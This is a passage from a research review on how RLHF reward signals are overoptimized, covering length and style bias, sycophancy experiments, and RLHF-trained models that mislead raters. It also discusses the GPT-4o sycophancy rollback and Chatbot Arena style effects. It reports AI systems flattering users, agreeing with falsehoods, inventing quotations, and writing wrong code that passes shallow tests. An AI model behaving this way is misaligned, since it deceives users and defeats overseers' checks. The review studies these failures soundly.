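*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found overoptimization in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences used as a proxy for the true reward. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

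Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the number of labels limits the gain, which Gao and colleagues had not reduced to a formula. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. Only more comparisons can, and they don't raise it much. With p at one half, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million multiplies the limit by only 1.41.

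Researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, even after random error had changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The experiment used best-of-N and reweighted sampled answers, so it didn't test policy training. It also didn't test biases that raters share, because the simulated raters' errors were random around the reward that the researchers treated as true.

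### Formatting

Formatting is harder to separate from length because lists and headings mostly appear in long answers. In one pair of sample answers from Singhal and colleagues, the formatting changed with training, but the gain in content was doubtful. Asked whether Korean men and women speak differently, the Stack policy gave two plain numbered points before training, including the false claim that Korean nouns have gender. After training, it gave three longer points under bold headings. Under "Tone", it stated that the Korean word for bread has two meanings depending on pitch, although standard Korean doesn't distinguish words this way. This is a single example, so we can't tell from it how often this happened.

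A chatbot's formatting habits may also come from training before RLHF. Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT without using any preference labels, and the models picked up its habit of using lists. An experiment on how much preference training adds to formatting would therefore have to count lists after the imitation stage and again after preference training, in answers of similar length.

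Reward models also react to broader patterns of style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and found that scores depended on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. A policy could therefore gain reward by imitating a favored model's style, even if raters never had an opinion about it.

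In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert argues that style is central to the value RLHF adds, not a trivial effect of training, and that it improves both capability and users' experience. A list of steps can be easier to follow than a paragraph. But his argument applies less well to the answer about Korean, where the headings organize false claims.

### Confidence before and after training

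The comparison of Llama 2 with other chatbots did not include a version from before RLHF. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) measured stated confidence and accuracy in the same model before and after training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. In some runs they subtracted points from the reward for each token the model wrote, and they repeated each setting four times.

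Without that length penalty, stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. This result goes against the idea that preference training necessarily makes a chatbot overconfident, especially since the reward model favored confidence. Fein and colleagues tested it and four other reward models, and all five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer opening with "I'm not entirely sure". A policy evidently doesn't have to learn its reward model's preferences. But Meta had put Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct through preference training before the experiment, which therefore measures only the effect of adding more. The earlier training could have already raised the model's confidence.

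Confidence rose when the reward penalized length:

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in the model's own words | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. The policy became slightly more confident overall, and its confidence became less predictive of whether it was right. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score poorly, so dropping a hedge raises the reward in two ways. This probably accounts for the higher confidence, but the accuracy loss could have another cause. A policy trained to be brief may leave out reasoning or details that helped it find the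 right answer, and brevity and confidence changed together in this experiment.

The more confident answers were therefore less accurate here, but they were also shorter. Singhal and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their results don't show whether longer answers contained more errors. At the same error rate per claim, longer answers would contain more errors in total, but they might also be more likely to include the fact the user needed.

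### After correcting for length

Developers now know about the preference for length and correct for it, so the problem found in the 2023 results may have largely gone away. Some evidence supports this. The Qwen3 experiment shows that a policy can improve without writing more, and the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were trained on data that the models' developers had curated to remove a preference for verbosity.

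But those corrections can go too far. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on grade-school math problems, each with a short correct solution, a wrong solution of similar length, and a correct solution padded to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether it is short or padded. An older reward model from OpenAssistant favored the padded solutions, while several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes below the wrong solution. A chatbot trained with one of these newer models might learn to answer too briefly for users who need every step.

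In the 2024 experiments on DPO and related methods, adding a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting policy, but it did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

A correction can also look successful on a fixed test set and fail once someone optimizes against it. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But this figure pools answers to different prompts, while best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high scores, and simple factual questions get short answers with low ones. Reward then rises with length overall even if length makes no difference within any prompt, and subtracting the overall trend would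 penalize the longer answers to each prompt. Something like this seems to have happened on AlpacaEval, where the four newest reward models all scored shorter answers higher within prompts after the correction. On the math problems, all five scored longer answers higher, and in one case best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the preference to another feature. In their proof, the same corrected reward model produces both outcomes, depending on the starting policy. An auditor therefore has to optimize a policy against the corrected reward and measure other features as well. The researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported enough to distinguish the two outcomes.

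Correcting for length could also change how often a model agrees with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the chatbot and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, since criticism takes longer to explain. In their training experiment, however, the length penalty didn't significantly change how often the policy gave in to a user.

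## Training experiments on sycophancy and persuasive wrong answers

A word count can show that training made answers longer, but no simple count can detect sycophancy or persuasive wrong answers. Researchers who study these effects usually need questions with known right answers. To study sycophancy, they also need a user who has taken a position, and to study persuasion, they need people to judge the answers.

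### Sycophancy in five assistants

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 for four behaviors. An assistant showed feedback sycophancy if it praised an argument, a poem or a math solution more when the user claimed to like it. It showed answer sycophancy if a hesitant remark, such as "I think the answer is Nitrogen, but I'm really not sure", changed its answer to a factual question. It showed mimicry if it repeated a user's mistake. For example, when a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, Claude 2 analyzed it as Plath's, although it could name Donne when asked who wrote it. The researchers also tested whether an assistant would back down from an answer when told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

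A wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When challenged, GPT-4 changed its first answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 86%. Switches from right to wrong were more common than switches from wrong to right.

These tests can't show that raters' preferences caused the behavior, because the study had no assistant trained without human feedback to compare with the five it tested. The researchers therefore also examined a set of preference labels, a reward model and a training run.

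### Which features predicted raters' choices

The labels came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A regression estimated each feature's effect on raters' choices, with the other features held constant.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in unseen pairs, close to the roughly 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Movva and colleagues' automatically extracted features did much worse on HH-RLHF, probably because the regression used GPT-4's judgments of broad qualities such as truthfulness and relevance, which depend on an answer's content.

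No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. In the main analysis it ranked just ahead of an authoritative tone. The raters also favored truthful answers.

The size of the agreement effect is uncertain because GPT-4 judged truthfulness without looking anything up. Users are often right, so if GPT-4 missed errors in answers that contradicted them, some of the preference for agreement estimated by the regression could be a preference for correct answers. The analysis also has no data on how long the raters took.

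### Convincing agreement against a correction

In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The team compared a curt correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), a correction with an explanation, and a reply that agreed with the user as convincingly as possible. The agreeing reply about the sun claimed that NASA's cameras have filters that make it look white.

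The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the curt correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence of a preference for flattery, because the curt correction gives the user no information and the agreeing reply is a full paragraph. In the fairer comparison, with the explained correction, the reward model usually favored the correction, but on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions it favored the agreeing reply 45% of the time. If the difficulty levels were equal in size, that figure is based on about 33 misconceptions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 60%.

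Five crowdworkers also compared each reply that agreed with a misconception against a reply that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not written the prompts, and the researchers barred them from using the internet or other fact-checking tools. Those who didn't already know the answer therefore couldn't check it, and raters with a very short timer are in nearly the same position. No comparison group was allowed to look things up, so the experiment can't show how many wrong choices a search would have prevented.

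Two features of the design favored the agreeing replies. First, the researchers drew 4,096 candidates for each agreeing reply and kept the one a reward model scored highest, to imitate what a very capable but sycophantic model might write. They describe this step only for the agreeing replies. Second, they measured the difficulty of each misconception by how likely Claude 2 rated it to be true. The hardest misconceptions are therefore those Claude 2 tended to accept, and a reward model from the same developer may have made the same mistakes. A reward model that treats a false claim as true will score agreement highly even if it has no bias toward agreeing with the user, and the same is true of a crowdworker who shares the misconception.

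Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling the judgments of more people as one remedy, but this helps only if most raters don't share the error. With five independent raters, the majority chooses a persuasive falsehood 32% of the time if each rater has a 40% chance of choosing it, and 68% of the time if each has a 60% chance.

### Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model

The researchers next measured sycophancy while optimizing answers against the same reward model, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. With best-of-N, they drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then kept the answer with the highest score. This reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased.

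Mimicry fell under one method and rose under the other, although both used the same reward model. The two methods started from different policies, and under the reweighting formula that difference can matter a great deal. Reinforcement learning could also have taught the policy a habit that earned reward on other requests and then carried over to the poems, whereas best-of-N only picks among answers that the policy already gives to a particular prompt. Sharma and colleagues say that the effects depend on details of the optimization and leave the explanation to later work.

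Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, must have contributed. A reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, but it persisted.

The team also made a "non-sycophantic" version of the reward model without retraining it, by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Best-of-N with this version consistently led to less sycophancy than with the original. The reward model could evidently recognize truthful answers better than its normal scores showed, so part of the problem was that it gave truth too little weight.

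Claude 2's reward model still had a high error rate on the hard misconceptions. The researchers instructed the helpful-only model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception and had different reward models choose among them. A perfect judge, which always picked a truthful answer if there was one, still chose sycophantic answers about 25% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user. Claude 2's reward model chose sycophantic answers about 75% of the time. So in roughly half of the hardest cases, a correction was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic answer higher. Optimization still reduced sycophancy overall, because the policy had been instructed to be sycophantic at the start.

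### A tilt that predicts the direction

The results for Claude 2 concern a single reward model, which Anthropic has long since replaced. Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on questions from the benchmark that Sharma's team had released. Each prompt expressed a false belief, either by hesitantly suggesting a wrong answer or by challenging the model's first answer. For every prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers endorsing the false belief and 64 correcting it, then compared the average scores of the two groups.

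On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar across question sets and types of reward model. So these reward models usually favor the correction, but they fail often enough to regularly affect users with mistaken beliefs.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether this tilt predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts into those where agreement scored higher and those where correction did, and applied best-of-N to answers from an ordinary instruction-tuned policy. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with false beliefs more often on the first set and less often on the second.

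It is unsurprising that a reward model selects the answers it scores highly, but this result is informative for two reasons. First, the researchers measured the tilt on answers that a different model wrote to specification, and it still predicted the choices among answers that the policy wrote on its own. Second, they used only average scores, and in theory a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the effect of an average gap. Any such reversals were too rare to change the direction for either set of prompts.

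The policy trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the whole set of prompts than the instruction-tuned one, even though most prompts had a tilt toward correction. This could happen if the increase in sycophancy on the prompts that favor agreement outweighed the decrease on the rest. Suppose agreement rises from 30% to 60% on the 35% of prompts that favor it, and falls from 20% to 10% on the rest. Overall agreement then rises from 23.5% to 27.5%. A policy that already corrects the user nearly every time on the easy prompts has little room to improve there. The paper doesn't report whether this happened.

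These experiments begin with finished reward models, so they support the link from reward model to trained model. The researchers did not examine the labels used to train the reward models. The tilt could have come from raters who like agreement, raters who share the users' misconceptions, or reward models that lack the relevant factual information.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

Sycophantic answers appeal to a belief the user already holds. A policy could also learn to make wrong answers convincing to people with no prior opinion. Wen and colleagues tested for this by having people judge the same model's answers from before and after RLHF. Ten students judged programs, and 35 freelancers recruited through Upwork judged answers about long texts. Most of the freelancers described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students.

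The reading questions came from QuALITY, a benchmark whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. The policy, Llama 2 7B, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. A rater saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. An average passage is about 3,750 words, which takes more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In three minutes a rater could read about a fifth of it, and also had to read the argument.

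The team hired 45 raters for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who always agreed with the model and some who seemed to have used ChatGPT. Raters earned more for correct judgments than for wrong ones and did not know which model had written an answer.

The researchers trained the policy in three ways. In the table, approval is the share of answers that raters accepted, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accepted. For a fair comparison, the researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

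| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

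Correctness barely increased in any of the three, so nearly all of the gain in approval came from presentation. Before RLHF, raters' error rate on the reading task was already not far below the 50% that guessing would give. After the model was trained on judgments of arguments, their error rate rose above 50%.

The measurements are fairly reliable. Depending on the setting, 71%, 76% and 90% of raters made more errors after RLHF, so the averages do not just reflect a few gullible people. The evidence for programming is weaker, with ten raters and a p-value of 0.049. Raters also did not put in less effort after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), and they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF. Using all the available time suggests that the limit constrained them, and perhaps that more time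 would have helped.

As a control, the team trained policies directly on correctness. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrong answers misled raters much less often. The misleading answers therefore depended on flaws in the reward, not on reinforcement learning alone.

### How the answers misled

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. One question asked about the effects of redirecting funds toward open-access journals, and both versions wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The untrained version argued in general terms. The trained one added what looked like quotations from the passage, with dollar figures for the benefit to national economies. A rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The figures didn't concern publishers' income,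 which a rater could have noticed without reading the passage.

The trained model also quoted real lines selectively. Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes shifted to defending the other option, which revealed the mistake. After RLHF, they consistently defended one option, and their causal errors were harder to spot.

Training changed the programs in ways that let wrong ones pass the students' tests. In one example, a wrong program from the untrained model passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test a student wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the student's. Wrong programs from the trained model also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students found it harder to locate mistakes by reading and relied on running tests. These programs were also less likely to contain the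 kind of error students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

A model can do all of this without intending to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues call the behavior unintended because the developers did not intend it. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. The detector had been nearly perfect at catching a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model. Detecting such errors may require a different method, or the RLHF model may have no internal record that its programs are wrong, leaving the detector nothing to find.

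### The passage the reward model never saw

Three other researchers later ran the study's published code and found that it shortened the stories in the reading task before the policy saw them. Each story was cut to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 86–89% did not, so in most cases the policy could only guess. When they reran the training, the policy learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

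The reward model had even less information. During policy training, its input was the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the text doesn't discuss the omission. If a policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, the policy can improve its score only by sounding better, so invented quotations are about what one would expect.

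The critics ran a corrected version of one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

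The corrected run shows that RLHF can teach a model to answer these questions correctly when it has the information. What went wrong before is less clear, because several things changed at once. The reward model's new instructions also included which quotations exactly matched the story. This check directly counters fabrication, and most raters don't have it. When the critics cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell while the learned reward rose. The critics' results therefore don't support their claim that the missing text fully explains the original pattern. The choice of model or the new instructions also made a difference, but the critics lacked the computing budget to find out which.

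The critics had no human raters judge their models, so it is unknown whether the corrected model's remaining wrong answers were more persuasive than before. Its higher accuracy doesn't rule this out. The critics also didn't rerun the setting with the other reading reward model, although that model had the same blind spot.

The original team replied that they had left the passage out deliberately. They argued that a rater with little time can't check a long passage for every answer, so a reward model without the passage imitates a realistic judge. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem.

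The reply is reasonable up to a point, because a reward model trained on the choices of raters who never opened the article would learn to reward arguments that sound right. But the raters in the study had the passage, and before RLHF they were right 57–59% of the time. Labels like theirs contain some information about correctness, which a reward model might learn if it could read the story. Removing the story removes that information entirely, so the experiment represents raters who check nothing rather than too little. The argument also doesn't justify shortening the story for the policy, since a chatbot can read the document it is given even when its raters are rushed.

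The criticism applies less to the programming task. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. But the critics did only small exploratory checks on this task, and say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect. The rise in the share of wrong programs that raters accepted, from 29.6% to 47.9%, is therefore the result of the three that the criticism weakens least, although it comes from the fewest raters.

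### What hurry has to do with it

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, and they applied it only to the people who tested the models, whose judgments were not used in training. They list raters of varying ability as a topic for future work.

One reward model for the reading task learned from 8,525 judgments collected for an earlier experiment, whose raters were told to do their best and had no time limit. It led to the largest increase in errors, from 42.9% to 58.5%. That could mean that unhurried labels don't prevent the problem, but it could equally mean that a reward model can't benefit from careful labels when it doesn't see the passage.

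The other learned from 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues suggest that such users often spend as little as a minute on a judgment. That would make them hurried in a sense, though not by a deadline or the risk of losing pay. The study has no record of how long these visitors took.

The two-test reward for programs comes closest to representing a rater under pressure, because it imitates the students' habit of running a few simple tests. The students may have tested so little because they were short of time, or because most people test short programs that way. Giving some students ten minutes and others an hour would have shown which. If the students with an hour had written harder tests, a reward based on those tests would have given the policy less reward for programs that work only on easy cases.

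## Evidence from deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

OpenAI gets feedback from ChatGPT's users, who numbered 500 million a week in April 2025, and Chatbot Arena has collected millions of votes. No laboratory experiment on raters approaches this scale. But companies usually change several things in a chatbot at once and disclose little about its training data, so researchers can rarely isolate a cause in these cases.

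### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. After watching the reactions over the weekend, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) late on Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

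OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models on several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It attributes only part of the problem to the clicks, saying that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift.

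Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but such changes could still cause trouble together. In an invented example, the reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user feedback. On the primary signal, answers that endorse a user's mistake score 0.3 points lower than answers that correct it, but on user feedback they score 0.9 points higher. Half of the answers endorse the mistake before training, and β is 5.

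| Weight on user feedback | Reward gap for endorsing the mistake | Share endorsing it after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.18 | 29% |
| 20% | −0.06 | 43% |
| 30% | +0.06 | 57% |

If two changes each move ten points of weight to user feedback, training still reduces sycophancy after either one alone but increases it after both.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares how users react to different versions, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

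User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. If users tend to reward agreement, an A/B test that measures their approval will favor the more agreeable version, so the test is a poor check on a reward with the same bias.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned to base feedback more on users' long-term satisfaction.

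### What the episode says about raters

The thumbs ratings came from users rather than hired raters. Like visitors to Chatbot Arena, these users had no deadline or pay at stake and little reason to check an answer. If their ratings did favor agreement, a lack of checking could be one cause, but deadlines and low pay could not. Users may also simply enjoy agreement, and someone praised for a business idea has no obvious fact to look up. They also rated one answer at a time, so they could not compare a flattering reply with a frank one they might have preferred.

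OpenAI doesn't blame its hired raters in either account, and it doesn't say what made up the primary reward signal. If the signal came partly from hired raters' comparisons, their labels helped to restrain sycophancy, which would be evidence against the idea that rushed rating causes it. But the signal could equally have come from AI judges or written rules. OpenAI could estimate the effect of the clicks by training the same model without them, but it has published no such comparison.

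### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

The research organization LMSYS originally ran Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how voting works. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models that the site has chosen. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that one model is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

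The public data don't show how long visitors take to vote. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists the key fields in its release of 140,000 votes, including the conversation, the winner and the formatting, but not the time spent. Surge AI claims that visitors skim for two seconds and click their favorite, but gives no timing data. It sells human ratings, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting free ones. Wen and colleagues suggest about a minute, also without timing data.

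Votes on Arena provide some indirect evidence of inattention. Since March 2026, Arena has converted a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favored the model on the left, and Arena added a term to its formula to correct for this. An answer's position doesn't affect its quality, so some of these voters must have been choosing with little care. But they had come to chat with one model, so they may have been less patient than people who came to compare two.

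*Chatbot Arena* (2024) checked the quality of visitors' votes by having experts judge a random sample of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. Visitors agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often. According to the paper, this difference was mostly due to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Agreement would probably have been lower for more evenly matched models.

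Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. This doesn't mean that 52% of the votes were wrong, because voters have four buttons and careful people can disagree when one of them calls a close pair a tie. But one of Surge AI's examples is a clear error, in which the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, which a voter could have worked out in under a minute.

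*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that open voting sites don't explicitly reward careful votes, and that careless votes are hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. This filter should help more against random clicking than against a habit many visitors share, such as picking the longer answer.

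### Rankings with style held constant

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. *Does style matter?* (2024), by Arena's operator LMSYS, adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, then ranks the models again. The table shows how this changed the ranks of some models from that period.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
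|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style mattered a good deal to the rankings below first place, though it didn't change which model came first. The size of the rank changes is somewhat misleading, because five models were tied for sixth and a small change in score could move any of them several ranks.

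Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. Without length in the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of visitors' apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for long answers, or for something that long answers tend to contain.

LMSYS cautions that the effect of response length could partly reflect quality, since a model that shows its reasoning on a hard question will write more and may also be right more often.

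Arena later added emojis and tone to the features it controls for, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Controlling for these features lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model and raised that of Claude 3.7. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some people ask to be insulted for fun, in which case a harsh answer is the right one.

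The preferences seem durable and not unique to one site. LMArena found that the effects of style stayed fairly stable over time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a competing leaderboard built from users' choices during ordinary chats, also reports strong preferences for length and formatting.

The operators don't regard these preferences as a defect, writing that "it’s not just what you say, but how you say it". Arena also declined to apply style control by default to its search leaderboard, where it found that style had different effects. Their defense of these preferences is fair for a site meant to measure what people like, since a clear layout helps readers and visitors can see the rankings with and without style control. It is weaker when the better-looking answer is wrong, as with the cake pans. The votes alone aren't enough to tell how often that happens.

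### The chat-tuned Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on the LMArena leaderboard, where it ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed it was the publicly released Llama 4 Maverick. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the released version was more concise and lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

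LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving Meta's experimental Maverick model. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It changed its policies and added the released version to the leaderboard. *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* (AiNews) reports that this version ranked well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

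Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically banned customized models and that Meta had labeled the model experimental.

The two versions are the closest public equivalent to a before-and-after comparison on a large commercial model. The experimental version, optimized for approval, gave longer, more decorated answers and ranked much higher. But Meta did not publish the data or method behind the customization, so outsiders can't tell whether the style came from preference labels, written instructions or both. The ranks also don't show whether the experimental version made more mistakes.

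Developers can also test several unreleased variants on the site and release the one that voters like best, which works like best-of-N applied to whole models. Critics simulated gains of over 100 points. Arena replied that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. Under the usual Elo formula, 11 points raises the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

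Arena's estimate covers only the gain from luck, when one of 50 equally good variants happens to score well at first. New votes correct that gain, but they would not correct one that arises because visitors prefer a variant's emojis. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements". This is true if improvement means more approval, but the Llama 4 case shows that approval can depend heavily on style.

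### How people rate a chatbot that agrees with them

Controlled studies can test whether users really approve of agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on conflicts between people. In one, 804 participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read an answer that sided with either the writer or the readers. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

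In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. They also rated the chatbot's reliability and moral character 6% to 9% higher. Yet its answers made them more certain they were in the right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" and "fair", so they evidently didn't see its agreement as flattery.

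The live experiment probably overstates how much people prefer sycophancy to honest advice, because the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have been in the right, and a balanced adviser would not condemn everyone. The experiment with Reddit posts is fairer on this point because readers had already judged the case.

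Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a less hostile comparison. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini one of four personas. An "objective" persona was told to put accuracy first while staying respectful, two others were told to agree, one more strongly than the other, and a baseline had no such instructions. Each of 200 participants discussed three debatable proposals, such as a four-day workweek, with one persona. After statistical adjustment, participants rated the objective persona lower than the baseline on five-point scales for respect (by 0.78 points), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52).

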